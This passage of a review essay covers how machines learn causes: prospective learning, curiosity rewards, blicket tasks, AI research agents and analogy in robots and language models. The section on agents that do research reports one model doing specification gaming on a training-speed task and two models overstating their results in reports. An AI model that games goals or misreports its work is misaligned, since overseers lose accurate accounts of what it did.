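The form of the time input acts as a constraint in the white paper's sense. Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, compared the rising and falling numbers with powers of the time, such as t and t². The rising and falling numbers were best when two tasks alternated, the powers were best when the task drifted steadily in one direction, and neither worked well on the other problem. So a learner needs some idea of what kind of change to expect before the data can help it. They also found that a network that could go back over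 its stored data needed about 250 examples to learn the alternating tasks, while one that saw each example only once needed roughly ten times as many.

None of these learners influenced what happened next. *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to learners that act, and tests it on a simple foraging problem. An agent moves along a track of seven cells with two food patches, three cells apart. Food appears at the patches in turn and then dwindles. The best strategy is to leave a patch before it is empty, go without food on the way, and reach the other patch just as its food appears.

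Three standard reinforcement learning methods never found this strategy unless they received the time as an input, and even then they needed orders of magnitude more experience than the prospective learner. After 200 steps of random movement, the prospective learner needed about 20 more to reach the best strategy. It did so by comparing possible routes, of which there are 729 with three moves available and a horizon of six steps.

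To compare routes, the agent needs to know how much food it would have found if it had been elsewhere. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues call these missing values counterfactuals and estimate them from other visits. The estimates don't require rung 3 knowledge on this track, because the food follows a fixed schedule that the agent can't affect, with no hidden factors or chance events. What the agent finds at a patch on one visit is therefore what it would have found there at the same point in any other cycle. The experiment is good evidence that learners should keep track of time, but a weak test of causal estimation. The environment is also very small, and the researchers leave more realistic ones to future work.

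### A list of requirements, not a ladder

The white paper's four abilities have no order. Some depend on others, but none contains another. A fixed causal model can answer causal questions without gathering new data, and a curious program could gather data endlessly without working out what causes what. Constraints make the other abilities possible, and continual learning is difficult only when memory or computing time is limited, since a learner could otherwise store everything and retrain from scratch.

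Vogelstein and colleagues claim that all four abilities are necessary. The later papers weaken this claim, because their learners predict alternating tasks without choosing their own data or learning any causes. Causal knowledge becomes necessary when a learner's actions have consequences or when it must adapt to arbitrary interventions, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem. A prospective learner may face only one predictable pattern of change.

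Causation is also one item among many in two lists of requirements from 2026. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes ten desirable properties of an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted life. The eighth, which involves causation, is a world model that predicts the consequences of possible actions and how uncertain those predictions are. Such a model contains only some rung 2 knowledge, as do the world models that Richens and colleagues recovered from agents with many goals.

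The white paper's other abilities also have counterparts on this list, including keeping old skills while learning new ones, working within limited memory and computation, and choosing what to observe. Meinert and colleagues state that the list is not ordered. They separate predicting outcomes, weighing them and planning for them because an agent can fail at any one of these without failing at the others. They know of no published test in which a single agent showed all ten properties.

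Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws on AI research, anthropology, law and economics to list 23 constraints on general intelligence. Bakshi argues that no single ingredient would be enough, unlike earlier critics of AI, who by Bakshi's account singled out causal reasoning, embodiment or the grounding of symbols in the world as the missing one.

Unlike the other two lists, Bakshi's includes a ladder, which arranges six of the constraints by level of description. It can't be a ladder in Pearl's sense, because its higher rungs don't contain the lower ones. Bakshi counts a constraint as separate only if it doesn't follow from any other, so meeting a higher constraint never guarantees meeting a lower one.

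## Curiosity and machines that choose their own experiments

Vogelstein and colleagues counted curiosity among their four abilities, but their formula has no symbol for it. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have written several formulas for curiosity. All of them reward a machine for finding something out, so it looks for informative data as an ordinary reinforcement learner looks for points.

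Curiosity belongs on rung 2 of Pearl's ladder when the machine gets its data by acting. The curious program in the hospital, like any online learner, gets rung 2 answers from the treatments it chooses. A baby who turns towards the more surprising of two screens is curious too, but she only changes which events she sees, so her data stay on rung 1.

### Prediction error, information gain and learning progress

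The simplest reward is the size of the learner's mistakes:

r = ‖s − ŝ‖²

Here ŝ is the state the learner predicted would follow its action, and s is the state that followed. The learner makes large mistakes where its world model is poor, so the reward leads it to explore there.

But some things stay unpredictable however long one studies them. Suppose the program can spend its time watching coin tosses, treating mildly ill patients or watching a clock. It forecasts each outcome as a probability, and its error is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened. It can already predict the clock, and it starts with a forecast of 0.5 for the other two.

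| Activity | Average error at first | Average error after long practice | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching a fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Predicting recovery in mild patients who get the drug | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Watching the clock | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the program has learned that 90% of these patients recover, it gets an average reward of 0.09 per patient, while each coin flip still gives it 0.25. So it goes back to the coin and stays there. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, because such a machine would keep watching a screen of random static forever.

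A reward for information gain avoids this:

r = D_KL( P(θ | data, o) ‖ P(θ | data) )

θ stands for whatever the learner doesn't know about the world, and o for the latest outcome. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the outcome has moved the learner's beliefs. A program that knows the coin is fair doesn't change its mind when the coin lands heads, so it earns nothing. The drawback is the cost of the calculation. The learner has to keep a probability for every way the world might be, which is impractical outside small problems, so most machines use approximations.

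Learning progress is a cheaper alternative:

r = (average error a while ago) − (average error now)

The program earns no reward from the coin. It earns a total of 0.16 from the patients while it is still improving, then nothing, and it moves on. It needs only a record of its own mistakes. Oddly, a network that forgets an old skill can earn the reward again by relearning it, though this may be useful in a continual learner.

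Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, notes that psychologists have often proposed that people are most interested in things just beyond what they know. Learning progress gives a reason for this, since people make no progress on tasks they have already mastered or cannot learn. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity*, simulated agents with different curiosity rewards, including novelty, surprise and information gain, and found that the ranking of these rewards depended on the environment and the goal of exploration.

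### Choosing an experiment to separate two causal graphs

Information gain also gives a rule for choosing an experiment before running it. Suppose half of the patients on a ward have an infection. All infected patients have a fever, and so do half of the others. Two graphs fit these records perfectly:

- infection → fever
- fever → infection, perhaps because a fever weakens the body's defences

In the second graph, 75% of patients get a fever for some other reason, two thirds of those then catch the infection, and nobody without a fever catches it. This gives exactly the same records, so reading more charts can't distinguish the graphs.

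A curious program that thinks the graphs equally likely starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. The expected information gain of an experiment is the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

gain = H(G) − Σ_o P(o) H(G | o)

G is the graph, o is a possible outcome, and H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The program has two options for the next patient.

1. **Keep her free of infection with a preventive antibiotic, and see whether she gets a fever.** On the first graph, the chance of a fever is 0.5. On the second, it is 0.75. If she gets one, the probability of the first graph falls to 0.4. If she doesn't, it rises to 0.67. The average uncertainty left is 0.95 bits, so the expected gain is 0.05 bits.
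2. **Keep her temperature normal, and test her for the infection.** On the first graph, the chance of an infection is 0.5. On the second, it is zero. If she is infected, the first graph must be right. If she isn't, its probability falls to 0.33. The average uncertainty left is 0.69 bits, so the expected gain is 0.31 bits.

Controlling the temperature is about six times as informative per patient as giving the antibiotic. If fever causes the infection, ten patients would give odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of that graph. Reaching the same odds with the antibiotic would take around 50 patients. Both experiments are on rung 2, and a learner that picks experiments at random would eventually find the right graph, but a curious learner that picks the more informative experiment would need fewer patients.

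Curiosity can't take the learner to rung 3, though. The no-harm model of the hospital and the independent-scores model predict the same result for every trial, so the expected information gain from using any trial to tell them apart is exactly zero. A program rewarded only for information would have no reason to run one for this purpose.

The calculation also needs a starting list of hypotheses. If a third factor missing from that list, such as a contaminated drip, caused both the fever and the infection, the program would divide probability between two wrong graphs and come to assign most of it to one of them.

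### Robots at play

Oudeyer gives the example of a baby who sees a box of sweets on top of a kitchen cupboard. If she tries to reduce her distance to the sweets, she will crawl to the cupboard and reach up in vain. She can't work out the odds of pushing a chair over to the cupboard and climbing it, because she can't yet imagine doing so. She is better off forgetting the sweets and playing. Some months later, when she can walk and push chairs around, the problem is easy.

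Oudeyer's best-known experiment with this idea put a four-legged robot on a baby's play mat, with toys and another robot that could answer its sounds. The principle behind it, described in Oudeyer and Smith's *How Evolution May Work Through Curiosity-Driven Developmental Process* (2016), is that progress in learning is itself the reward. The robot first discovered what it could do with the objects and later began to exchange sounds with the other robot, an order nobody had programmed.

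In a later experiment by Forestier and colleagues, which Oudeyer describes in detail, a humanoid robot sat among objects that included a ball out of its reach. Its hand could push a joystick that moved a toy crane, and the crane could push the ball. The robot didn't know that any object could move another. If it had been rewarded only for moving the ball, it would have taken a very long time to succeed, because almost no random arm movement touches the joystick in the right way.

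The robot set its own goals, such as moving its hand to the left or pushing the joystick, and spent its time on those where it was improving fastest. It began by moving its hand and hit the joystick by accident. Because it kept what it learned from side effects, it practised with the joystick next, then discovered the crane and the ball, all within a few hours. It ignored objects that it couldn't control, such as another robot moving around nearby, which would have held the attention of a machine designed to seek prediction errors.

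The robot discovered a causal chain from hand to ball by intervening at one end. It needed only the part of rung 2 that concerns its own actions, as did the agents with many goals that Richens and colleagues studied.

Curiosity sometimes affects how fast a machine learns more than how well it learns. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to carry out instructions that combine actions with objects. The experimenters rewarded some robots for exploring all their senses, including the voice that gave feedback, and others for exploring only sight, touch and the position of their own bodies. A third group got no reward for exploring. After practising a third of the possible combinations, the most curious robots succeeded at 85.1% of the rest. The robots without curiosity eventually generalised about as well, but took much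 longer. OIST, the Japanese institute that ran the study, reports in *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language* that the curious robots learned in half the time the others took.

### Causal curiosity

None of these rewards is defined in terms of causes. In *Causal Curiosity*, Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues (2021) proposed one that is. Their learner controlled a simulated robot hand and received blocks that differed in hidden properties such as weight. It tried the same sequence of movements on every block and earned a reward when the results fell into two clearly separate groups.

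Lifting is a good movement by this standard, because light blocks rise and heavy ones stay on the table. Pushing is often worse, since how far a block slides may depend on its weight, size and shape together, which makes their effects hard to separate. The reward therefore favours movements that isolate one cause, as a scientist would by changing one thing at a time. The learner discovered lifting by itself and sorted the blocks by weight without labels. Conventional planners that were given labels needed about 2.5 times as much data.

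The comparison is causal because the learner repeats the same movements with each block. Only the block differs between tries, so a difference in the result must come from the block or from chance. The learner ends up with a label such as "heavy" or "light", not a causal graph, and it can't tell whether the label stands for weight or for some other property that always goes with weight in the blocks it was given.

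### Blickets

In a standard psychology experiment on how children find causes, a child gets some objects and a machine that lights up and plays music when the right objects, called blickets, are on it. She has to find out which objects are blickets. Physics and previous experience don't help, so she can only learn by trying objects and seeing what happens.

*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) used two kinds of virtual blicket machine. A disjunctive machine lights up if at least one blicket is on it, and a conjunctive machine needs at least two. The belief that a machine is conjunctive, for example, is an overhypothesis, a general belief about how causes work that narrows down the specific possibilities.

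The overhypothesis determines which experiments are useful. Testing one object at a time is sensible for a disjunctive machine, but it never activates a conjunctive one, so a child who believed that one blicket is enough would conclude that there are no blickets. In earlier work by Kosoy and colleagues, children aged four to six explored in many different ways, which suggests that they were considering more than one kind of machine.

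Reinforcement learning programs did much worse. Kosoy and colleagues trained them for up to 3 million steps and quizzed them on the blickets at the end of each game. The programs with a memory did well on the rules they had trained on, but none did well on rules held back for the test. They could quickly tell whether a new machine was conjunctive or disjunctive, but not which objects were blickets. Kosoy and colleagues conclude that the programs mostly memorised patterns, but add that there were only a handful of possible rules, so the programs may have seen too few to generalise.

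Another result from the same paper bears more directly on curiosity. A decision transformer, a program that learned by imitating recorded games, could score at most 3. It scored 0.16 after learning from random games and 0.14 after learning from games played by one of the trained programs, which went to the quiz too soon. It scored 2.37 when it learned from random players that had to make 15 random moves before the quiz.

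### What the choice of experiment is worth

Interactive blicket tasks can distinguish between skill at drawing conclusions from evidence and skill at deciding what evidence to get. *Interactive Visual Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces one such task, IVRE. It has nine objects, of which one to four are blickets, and the machine is always disjunctive. The solver first sees four scenes with some objects on the machine, then gets up to ten trials of its own.

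Each trial of the machine has a yes-or-no result, so it can yield at most 1 bit. There are 126 ways to choose four blickets from nine objects, and identifying the right one takes nearly 7 bits. Without the opening scenes, a solver would sometimes need at least seven trials even with perfect choices, and careless choices quickly use up the allowed trials.

| Solver | Solved from the opening scenes | Solved by the end |
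|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 98% |
| Program with exact reasoning, tests the most uncertain object | 2% | 84% |
| Program with exact reasoning, tests objects at random | 2% | 34% |
| Best trained network | 14% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 10% | 26% |

The two programs in the middle rows reason the same way, by listing every set of blickets that fits the evidence so far. They differ only in what they try next, which accounts for the 50-percentage-point gap between them. Of the 54 people, 53 solved the task.

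GPT-4's 26% dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how current models perform. The rest of the comparison won't become outdated, because it concerns the value of a good trial rather than the ability of a particular system.

### Seeking control

A curious learner may also prefer things that it can influence. Empowerment is a reward for this:

E = max I(A; S′)

Empowerment is the maximum of I(A; S′) over all the ways of choosing actions. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between the learner's action A and the next state S′, which is the number of bits that the next state reveals about the action. A working light switch gives 1 bit of empowerment, and a television showing static gives none. A drug that raises the recovery rate from 0.7 to 0.9 gives the doctor about 0.05 bits, because most patients would have had the same outcome with or without it.

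Empowerment is a rung 2 quantity, since it depends on what happens when the learner acts. Eunice Yiu, Alison Gopnik and colleagues have argued that it connects reinforcement learning with causal learning, because a learner with a better causal model can control more, and trying to control more improves that model. They found that children and adults attend to how controllable and how variable outcomes are when choosing what to try. BOLD's *What AI researchers can learn from children's learning* reports that infants prefer situations in which things depend on their own actions, and that artificial agents with an empowerment reward learn complex tasks faster.

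Pursuing empowerment gives a learner a reason to seek causal knowledge, but only about things it can influence. A learner that pursued empowerment alone would have no reason to find out why the sun rises or what caused last year's epidemic.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared children aged 8 to 12, adults and AI agents in Crafter, a game resembling Minecraft. For each player, they measured the diversity of situations visited, the novelty of events seen, and empowerment. All three correlated with progress in the game, for both children and adults. In children, progress correlated more strongly with diversity and empowerment than with novelty. Diversity rose quickly and levelled off, while empowerment kept growing.

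The paper interprets this as a sign that players look for novelty first and control later. But this is a correlation, and the causation may well run the other way, since players who have made progress have better tools, which give them more control.

Another kind of curiosity concerns what to practise. MindBlog's *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a 2026 study by Poli and colleagues, who measured how 275 infants aged 8 to 15 months explored and then built the same tendencies into neural networks. The networks could choose among 20 cognitive tasks during training and had to work under brain-like physical limits. They came to resemble human brains in their development and structure, and could combine skills in new ways. Poli and colleagues conclude that curiosity both results from complex brains and helps produce them.

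This would be an important finding, but the evidence from infants only shows how they explore. As MindBlog points out, a network that reproduces some features of a brain need not have developed in the same way. The networks' choices are also not interventions in Pearl's sense. Choosing to practise a memory task changes which data the network gets, just as turning towards a screen changes what an infant sees, but it doesn't change anything inside the task.

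### Learning to experiment from records

Curious machines gather their own data, but Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a machine can learn how to experiment without ever having run an experiment itself.

Suppose a program studies the records of a doctor who has worked at many hospitals. At each one, she tried a few treatments on a few patients and then gave everybody the one that worked best. The best treatment was different each time, so memorising it is useless, but her strategy of testing first and then using the result stayed the same. A program that learns to imitate her will also test first at a hospital it has never seen, and will discover a treatment that never appeared in the records.

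Lampinen and colleagues proved that this is possible in principle, and then trained agents only to imitate an expert. In testing, the agents found and used causal links that were absent from the training data, and applied the strategy to new sets of variables. In a more complex environment, written explanations helped them generalise, even when two possible causes had always occurred together in training. Language models could do something similar when given a prompt with a few example experiments and explanations.

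The records contain the expert's interventions, so the causal hierarchy theorem doesn't rule this out. But the program must be free to intervene when it arrives at the new hospital, because the strategy would be useless if it could only watch. The result is closest to that of Dasgupta and colleagues, whose agents learned to gather information in causal puzzles by being rewarded for good answers, although Lampinen's agents got no rewards.

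Curiosity, in the sense of a reward for information, is not a rung on Pearl's ladder. It is one way to get a machine that experiments well, but imitation is another. Complete knowledge of rung 2 would not include curiosity, since a program that knew the result of every possible intervention would have nothing left to be curious about.

### Agents that do research

Language models have read many accounts of experiments, and developers now let them run their own. In one 2026 test, an AI agent receives a sample of an unknown material and a simulator of how heat passes through it. The agent can design four experiments, and must then report the sample's properties and predict a measurement that it isn't allowed to make. The simulator's physics may be wrong, for instance because it leaves out heat that escapes through the sides. When the physics was wrong, only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2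 were reliable at their default settings. This task is much harder than finding blickets, because the agent also has to consider that the simulator it reasons with might be wrong.

Research on AI itself is a natural test for machines that choose their own experiments, because each training run is an intervention in which the agent changes one thing about how a network learns and measures the result. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that a model carried out the later stages of another model's training on its own, from fairly vague instructions. In *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three models tried to shorten the time it takes to train a small image classifier to 94% accuracy. Claude Fable 5 got the best result, but it also did the most specification gaming, which means meeting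 the letter of a goal while defeating its purpose. A machine rewarded for gaining information has less reason to do that than one rewarded for a short training time.

Both tasks have a clear target. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a benchmark of 25 research problems in which agents get 12 hours on powerful chips and have to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target.

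In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran the most direct test of invention (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). AI agents had to find their own training method that improved training as much as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method human researchers had recently published in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The agents had never seen the paper describing that method, and they could run experiments that cost thousands of dollars in computing time.

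GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports. This is a serious fault in an experimenter, because an agent that misreads its last experiment will also choose the next one badly.

The agents could intervene as much as their budget allowed, so they weren't short of rung 2 data. They seem to have lacked a good hypothesis to test, as Oudeyer's baby did with the chair. Information gain ranks experiments by how well they distinguish between hypotheses already under consideration, so it can't help with a training method no one has thought of yet.

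The test is limited to a single invention, and a method that took skilled people a good deal of work is a high bar. The two models are also no longer their makers' strongest. The evaluation group METR found in November that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Epoch AI also tried two newer models, but these already knew of the human method, so their results couldn't show whether they would have invented it. They did better than the older models but still didn't match the method in full.

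## Analogical reasoning and the transfer of causal knowledge

A machine that ranks experiments by information gain can only compare hypotheses it already has. People often get new hypotheses by analogy, using a case they understand as a model for one they don't. An analogy can save a learner from working out a causal structure from scratch, but it can also supply the wrong structure.

### Structure mapping

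The standard account of analogy comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), she argued that two things can form a good analogy without having many features in common. For example, 3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4, and 3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400. The second analogy is as good as the first, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200.

Gentner's theory divides knowledge into attributes and relations. An attribute concerns one object, such as the sun being yellow. A relation connects two or more objects, such as a planet revolving around the sun. Some relations connect other relations, as when the sun's attraction causes the planet to revolve. People interpret an analogy by pairing up the objects, dropping the attributes and keeping relations, preferring those that belong to a connected system. She calls this preference systematicity.

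Suppose water flows through a pipe from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher. A student who understands this wants to know what happens when a metal bar connects a cup of hot coffee to an ice cube. The beaker corresponds to the coffee, the vial to the ice cube, the pipe to the bar, the water to the heat, and the pressure to the temperature.

| The water | The heat | Does the student carry it over? |
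|---|---|---|
| The beaker is cylindrical | The coffee is cylindrical | No, it is an attribute |
| The beaker is wider than the vial | The coffee is wider than the ice cube | No, it connects to nothing else |
| The pressure is higher in the beaker | The temperature is higher in the coffee | Yes |
| Water flows through the pipe to the vial | Heat flows through the bar to the ice cube | Yes |
| The difference in pressure causes the flow | The difference in temperature causes the flow | Yes, and it connects the two rows above |

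The coffee is paired with the beaker because each is the source of a flow, even though coffee looks much more like water.

The student can now draw conclusions about heat that nobody has taught her. Water stops flowing when the pressures are equal, so heat should stop flowing when the temperatures are equal, which is correct. She might also conclude that the coffee gets measurably lighter as it cools, because the beaker gets lighter as the water leaves, but it doesn't. Gentner's (2025) encyclopedia entry *Analogy* calls such conclusions candidate inferences, because an analogy doesn't guarantee that they are true. They must also be consistent with what the student already knows about the new case.

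### When causes decide the mapping

Systematicity usually favours causal knowledge, even though the rule doesn't mention causes. In one of Gentner's examples, someone explains how a warm house loses heat in winter by comparing heat to water. The listener knows that a vessel of water can have a lid, and that puncturing the vessel makes water flow out. The lid could correspond to the roof, but that wouldn't help explain the heat loss. The puncture does help, and the rule favours it because the relation "causes" connects the puncture to the flow.

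Gentner deliberately did not define people's preference in analogies as a preference for causes, since that would exclude mathematical analogies like the one about 3 and 6. Other psychologists, including Keith Holyoak, argue that causal analogies need a different kind of processing, because causes let people predict whether something will happen in the new case. Gentner's side replies that people make the same pattern of inferences in causal, perceptual and mathematical analogies.

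However, systematicity can't show whether a causal story is true. In the analogy between the hospital and fires, fire size corresponds to severity, so one should compare fires of the same size to find out whether fire engines help.

Matching severity instead with the amount of water in the street after the fire would be a mistake, even though both go with worse outcomes, because the engines put the water there. Comparing only fires with equally wet streets would hide part of what the engines did, and the adjustment formula would give the wrong effect. The useful mapping matches severity with something that also comes before the treatment and affects it.

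Even the right mapping can omit a confounder. If dispatchers send more engines on windy nights, and wind spreads fires, then wind is a second confounder. Nothing in the hospital corresponds to wind, so the analogy alone would not lead anyone to record it.

### Analogies and counterfactuals

Analogies and counterfactuals both involve reasoning about a case that nobody has observed. A counterfactual keeps the model and the individual and changes one fact. When we ask whether the treated patient would have recovered without the drug, we keep her illness and frailty the same and change only the treatment. An analogy applies the same pattern of relations to different objects. The fire has its own hidden factors and probabilities, so the hospital's figure of 0.40 does not apply to it.

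This gives an analogy an extra way to fail. A correct model of the hospital gives correct counterfactual answers about the hospital, but it could still be wrong about fires.

Analogy isn't a rung above counterfactuals. If it were, someone who knew every analogy could answer all the rung 3 questions, and someone who knew all the rung 3 answers would still be unable to settle some analogies. The first condition fails because someone who knows only that hospitals and fires share a causal diagram can't work out a single recovery rate. The second fails for causal analogies when the rung 3 answers are known for both cases, because those answers determine both diagrams, which can be compared to see whether they match. Analogies between numbers or shapes needn't involve causes, so they fall outside the ladder.

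There is some evidence that an animal can follow a causal connection without being able to map one arrangement onto another, which would make analogy a separate ability. Gentner's encyclopedia entry describes a study in which apes and children had to find a hidden reward by matching containers in one arrangement with those in another. Gorillas, orangutans and three-year-olds succeeded only when something like a tube physically linked the matching places, while chimpanzees, bonobos and four-year-olds needed only a visual link.

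An analogy helps a learner of causal models most by narrowing the search. There are 25 possible causal diagrams for fire size, engines and damage, even if we ignore hidden common causes, and the analogy with the hospital picks out one as a hypothesis that experiments can test.

In the ward where fever and infection go together, an analogy can reduce the number of patients a program needs to study. When the program started with even odds on the two directions of causation, it needed about ten patients, with their temperatures kept normal, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1 that fever causes the infection. If it instead starts at 9 to 1, because fever is known to weaken the body's defences in a similar illness, it needs only seven. If the analogy is wrong and the infection causes the fever, half of these patients will be infected anyway, and the first infected patient will show the mistake. A bad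 analogy does little harm here because the experiment is easy to run and decisive, but it would do far more in a field where nobody can run one.

The harder problem for people may be thinking of the right analogy. In a study that Gentner describes, participants had to make a persuasive argument about a situation that resembled the plot of a popular film they had seen. The film was used by 70% of participants when the situation also looked like it on the surface, and by 30% when only the underlying relations matched. Experts are better at thinking of the right analogy within their own field.

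### A robot that reuses its grasps

Sheikhlar and Thórisson (2024), in *Causal Generalization via Goal-Driven Analogy*, built analogy into a system that learns causal models by acting. They object that earlier programs drew analogies wherever they found similarities, whether or not these helped the program reach a goal. Their program, which extends a system called AERA, looks for an analogy only when it can't quite reach a goal with its existing models.

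Each of its models has the form "if these conditions hold and I give this command, that result follows", with a confidence between 0 and 1 equal to the share of the evidence so far that supports the model. The method has four steps.

1. Compare the goal with the results of known models, and pick a model whose result matches.
2. Compare that model's conditions with the current situation. If only some of them match, make a new model that keeps those and drops the rest.
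3. Give the new model a confidence equal to the old model's confidence multiplied by the familiarity of the situation, which measures the overlap between the two sets of facts.
4. Predict the result, give the command, and raise or lower the confidence according to what happens.

If reaching the goal takes several steps, the program works backwards from the goal and adapts a chain of models in this way. The paper calls this backward search abduction, whereas Pearl uses the word for inferring the hidden factors in a case that has already happened.

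In the test, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up a small cube with its gripper slightly open and a large cube with its gripper wide open. It then had to pick up two spheres and a cylinder. Their shapes were new but their sizes were familiar. For a large sphere, the program found that three of the four conditions for the wide grip matched. It dropped the requirement that the object be a cube, kept the requirement that it be large, gave the new model a confidence of 0.75 and used it to grasp the sphere. (Familiarity, as the paper defines it, is the number of shared facts divided by the number in either set, which would seem to make it 0.6, since being a sphere is a fifth fact.)

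This shows that the mechanism works, but the task made it easy to drop the right condition. The program dropped shape because it didn't match, without any evidence that shape was irrelevant. If the robot had met a cube of a third size instead, shape would have matched and size would not, so by the same rules the program would have dropped size from both models. The narrow and wide grips would then have had the same confidence, and the robot would have had to find the right one by trial. Sheikhlar and Thórisson intend new models as hypotheses for the robot to test, so this would still be a success, but a slower one.

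By Gentner's definitions, treating a large sphere like a large cube is closer to ordinary similarity than to analogy, because it relies on a shared attribute, size. A better test of analogy would be whether the robot could use what it learned about grippers to close a drawer with a hook. The paper cites Pearl's ladder as a guiding principle. The robot's models describe the results of its own commands, so they contain some rung 2 knowledge, but nothing in the test requires rung 3.

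### The dispute over language models

In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on several kinds of analogy problems, without any training on them. They concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in the model. In one of their tests, which used strings of letters, the task was to change "i j k l" in the same way that "a b c d" changes to "a b c e". Most people answer "i j k m".

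The alphabet appears often in internet text, so GPT-3 could have been relying on familiar sequences. To check, Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested the same relations with different materials. They made new alphabets by shuffling some letters or replacing them with symbols. For example, if an alphabet begins "k d r w m" and "k d r" becomes "k d w", then "d r w" becomes "d r m". They made similar changes to story problems and to number puzzles that involve filling a gap in a grid of digits.

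| Test | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest letter strings, normal and invented alphabets together | 75% | 45% |
| Number grids, original | 72% | 81% |
| Number grids, gap moved from the bottom right corner | 77% | 48% |
| Number grids, symbols instead of digits | 70% | 79% |
| Stories, right answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
| Stories, right answer listed second | 78% | 72% |
| Stories, right answer reworded | 70% | 72% |

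The stories bear most directly on causation. In one, a mule thinks some pears look rotten, wants them so that he can check, can't reach them and is disappointed. The two possible answers are stories about a girl in a record shop. In the right one, she thinks the records look bad, wants to buy them to find out, and can't afford them. In the wrong one, she wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides that they are probably boring. Both have the same objects and most of the same events, but her low opinion of the records causes her to want them only in the right one. GPT-4 often chose the right answer, but the order of the answers affected its choices, which shouldn't have happened. With only 18 stories, the effect of rewording is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

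The strongest evidence against analogical reasoning in the models is that they did worse when the gap in the number grids was moved, since this leaves the relations unchanged. But their success with symbols is evidence for it, because arbitrary symbols are far less familiar in a grid than digits. People also did badly on letter problems that required a further step, such as applying the rule to a longer string, getting 36% right.

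Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy, because a model has to work out each letter's position. They gave GPT-4 the ability to write and run code, which it used to turn letters into position numbers. It then did about as well as people, while the version without code did much worse. It did equally well with a second invented alphabet that had not been published, so it can't simply have memorised the answers. (The "counterfactual tasks" in the title are problems with unusual rules, and have nothing to do with rung 3.)

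Lewis and Mitchell answered that people can tell which letter follows b in an invented alphabet without knowing that b is the sixth letter. The models could do this, and GPT-4 gave the next letter correctly every time. This makes it hard to blame counting for all the failures, at least when the rule involves only neighbouring letters. It also suggests that the code helped partly by translating an unfamiliar alphabet into the familiar sequence 1, 2, 3. But GPT-4 produced that translation itself, and seeing that a strange problem has the same structure as a familiar one is a large part of what people mean by analogy.

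Newer models have made the original argument mostly outdated. In November 2026, Long, Xu and Parhi gave five models 1,200 problems each in a shuffled alphabet (*Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*). The rule involved the next letter in the alphabet in half of the problems and skipping a letter in the other half.

| Model | Next letter | Skipping a letter |
|---|---|---|
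| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

On the problems that skip a letter, four of the five models beat the 51.5% that people scored in the earlier study by Webb and his co-authors. GPT-5.4, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, got 89.3% of the next-letter problems right even when set to reason only briefly. The weaker models tended to fail at finding and replacing an out-of-order letter, which GLM-5.3 managed in 7% of the harder cases. These results call for caution because all the problems used a single alphabet, and newer models may have been trained on such problems, which have been public since 2023.

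Letter strings contain no causes, so success with them doesn't show that a model can transfer causal knowledge. *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) comes closer to testing this, with 200 puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle disguises something from everyday life or physics, such as rings sliding down a pole, candles burning on a cake or ice melting. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change and must produce the result for a new grid. Several puzzles are about melting but differ in its cause. In one, ice melts if it touches hot water, and in another only if sunlight falls on it, so a solver who merely recognises ice will get some of these puzzles wrong.

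People gave an exactly correct answer 58% of the time, with one attempt. GPT 5.2 solved 48% of the puzzles in at least one of 12 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro 29%, Grok 4.1 Fast 19% and Claude Opus 4.5 7%. These models date from around the end of 2025, and the researchers ran each one at its default reasoning setting, which may have lowered some of the scores. Even so, people did better with one attempt than any of the models did with 12.

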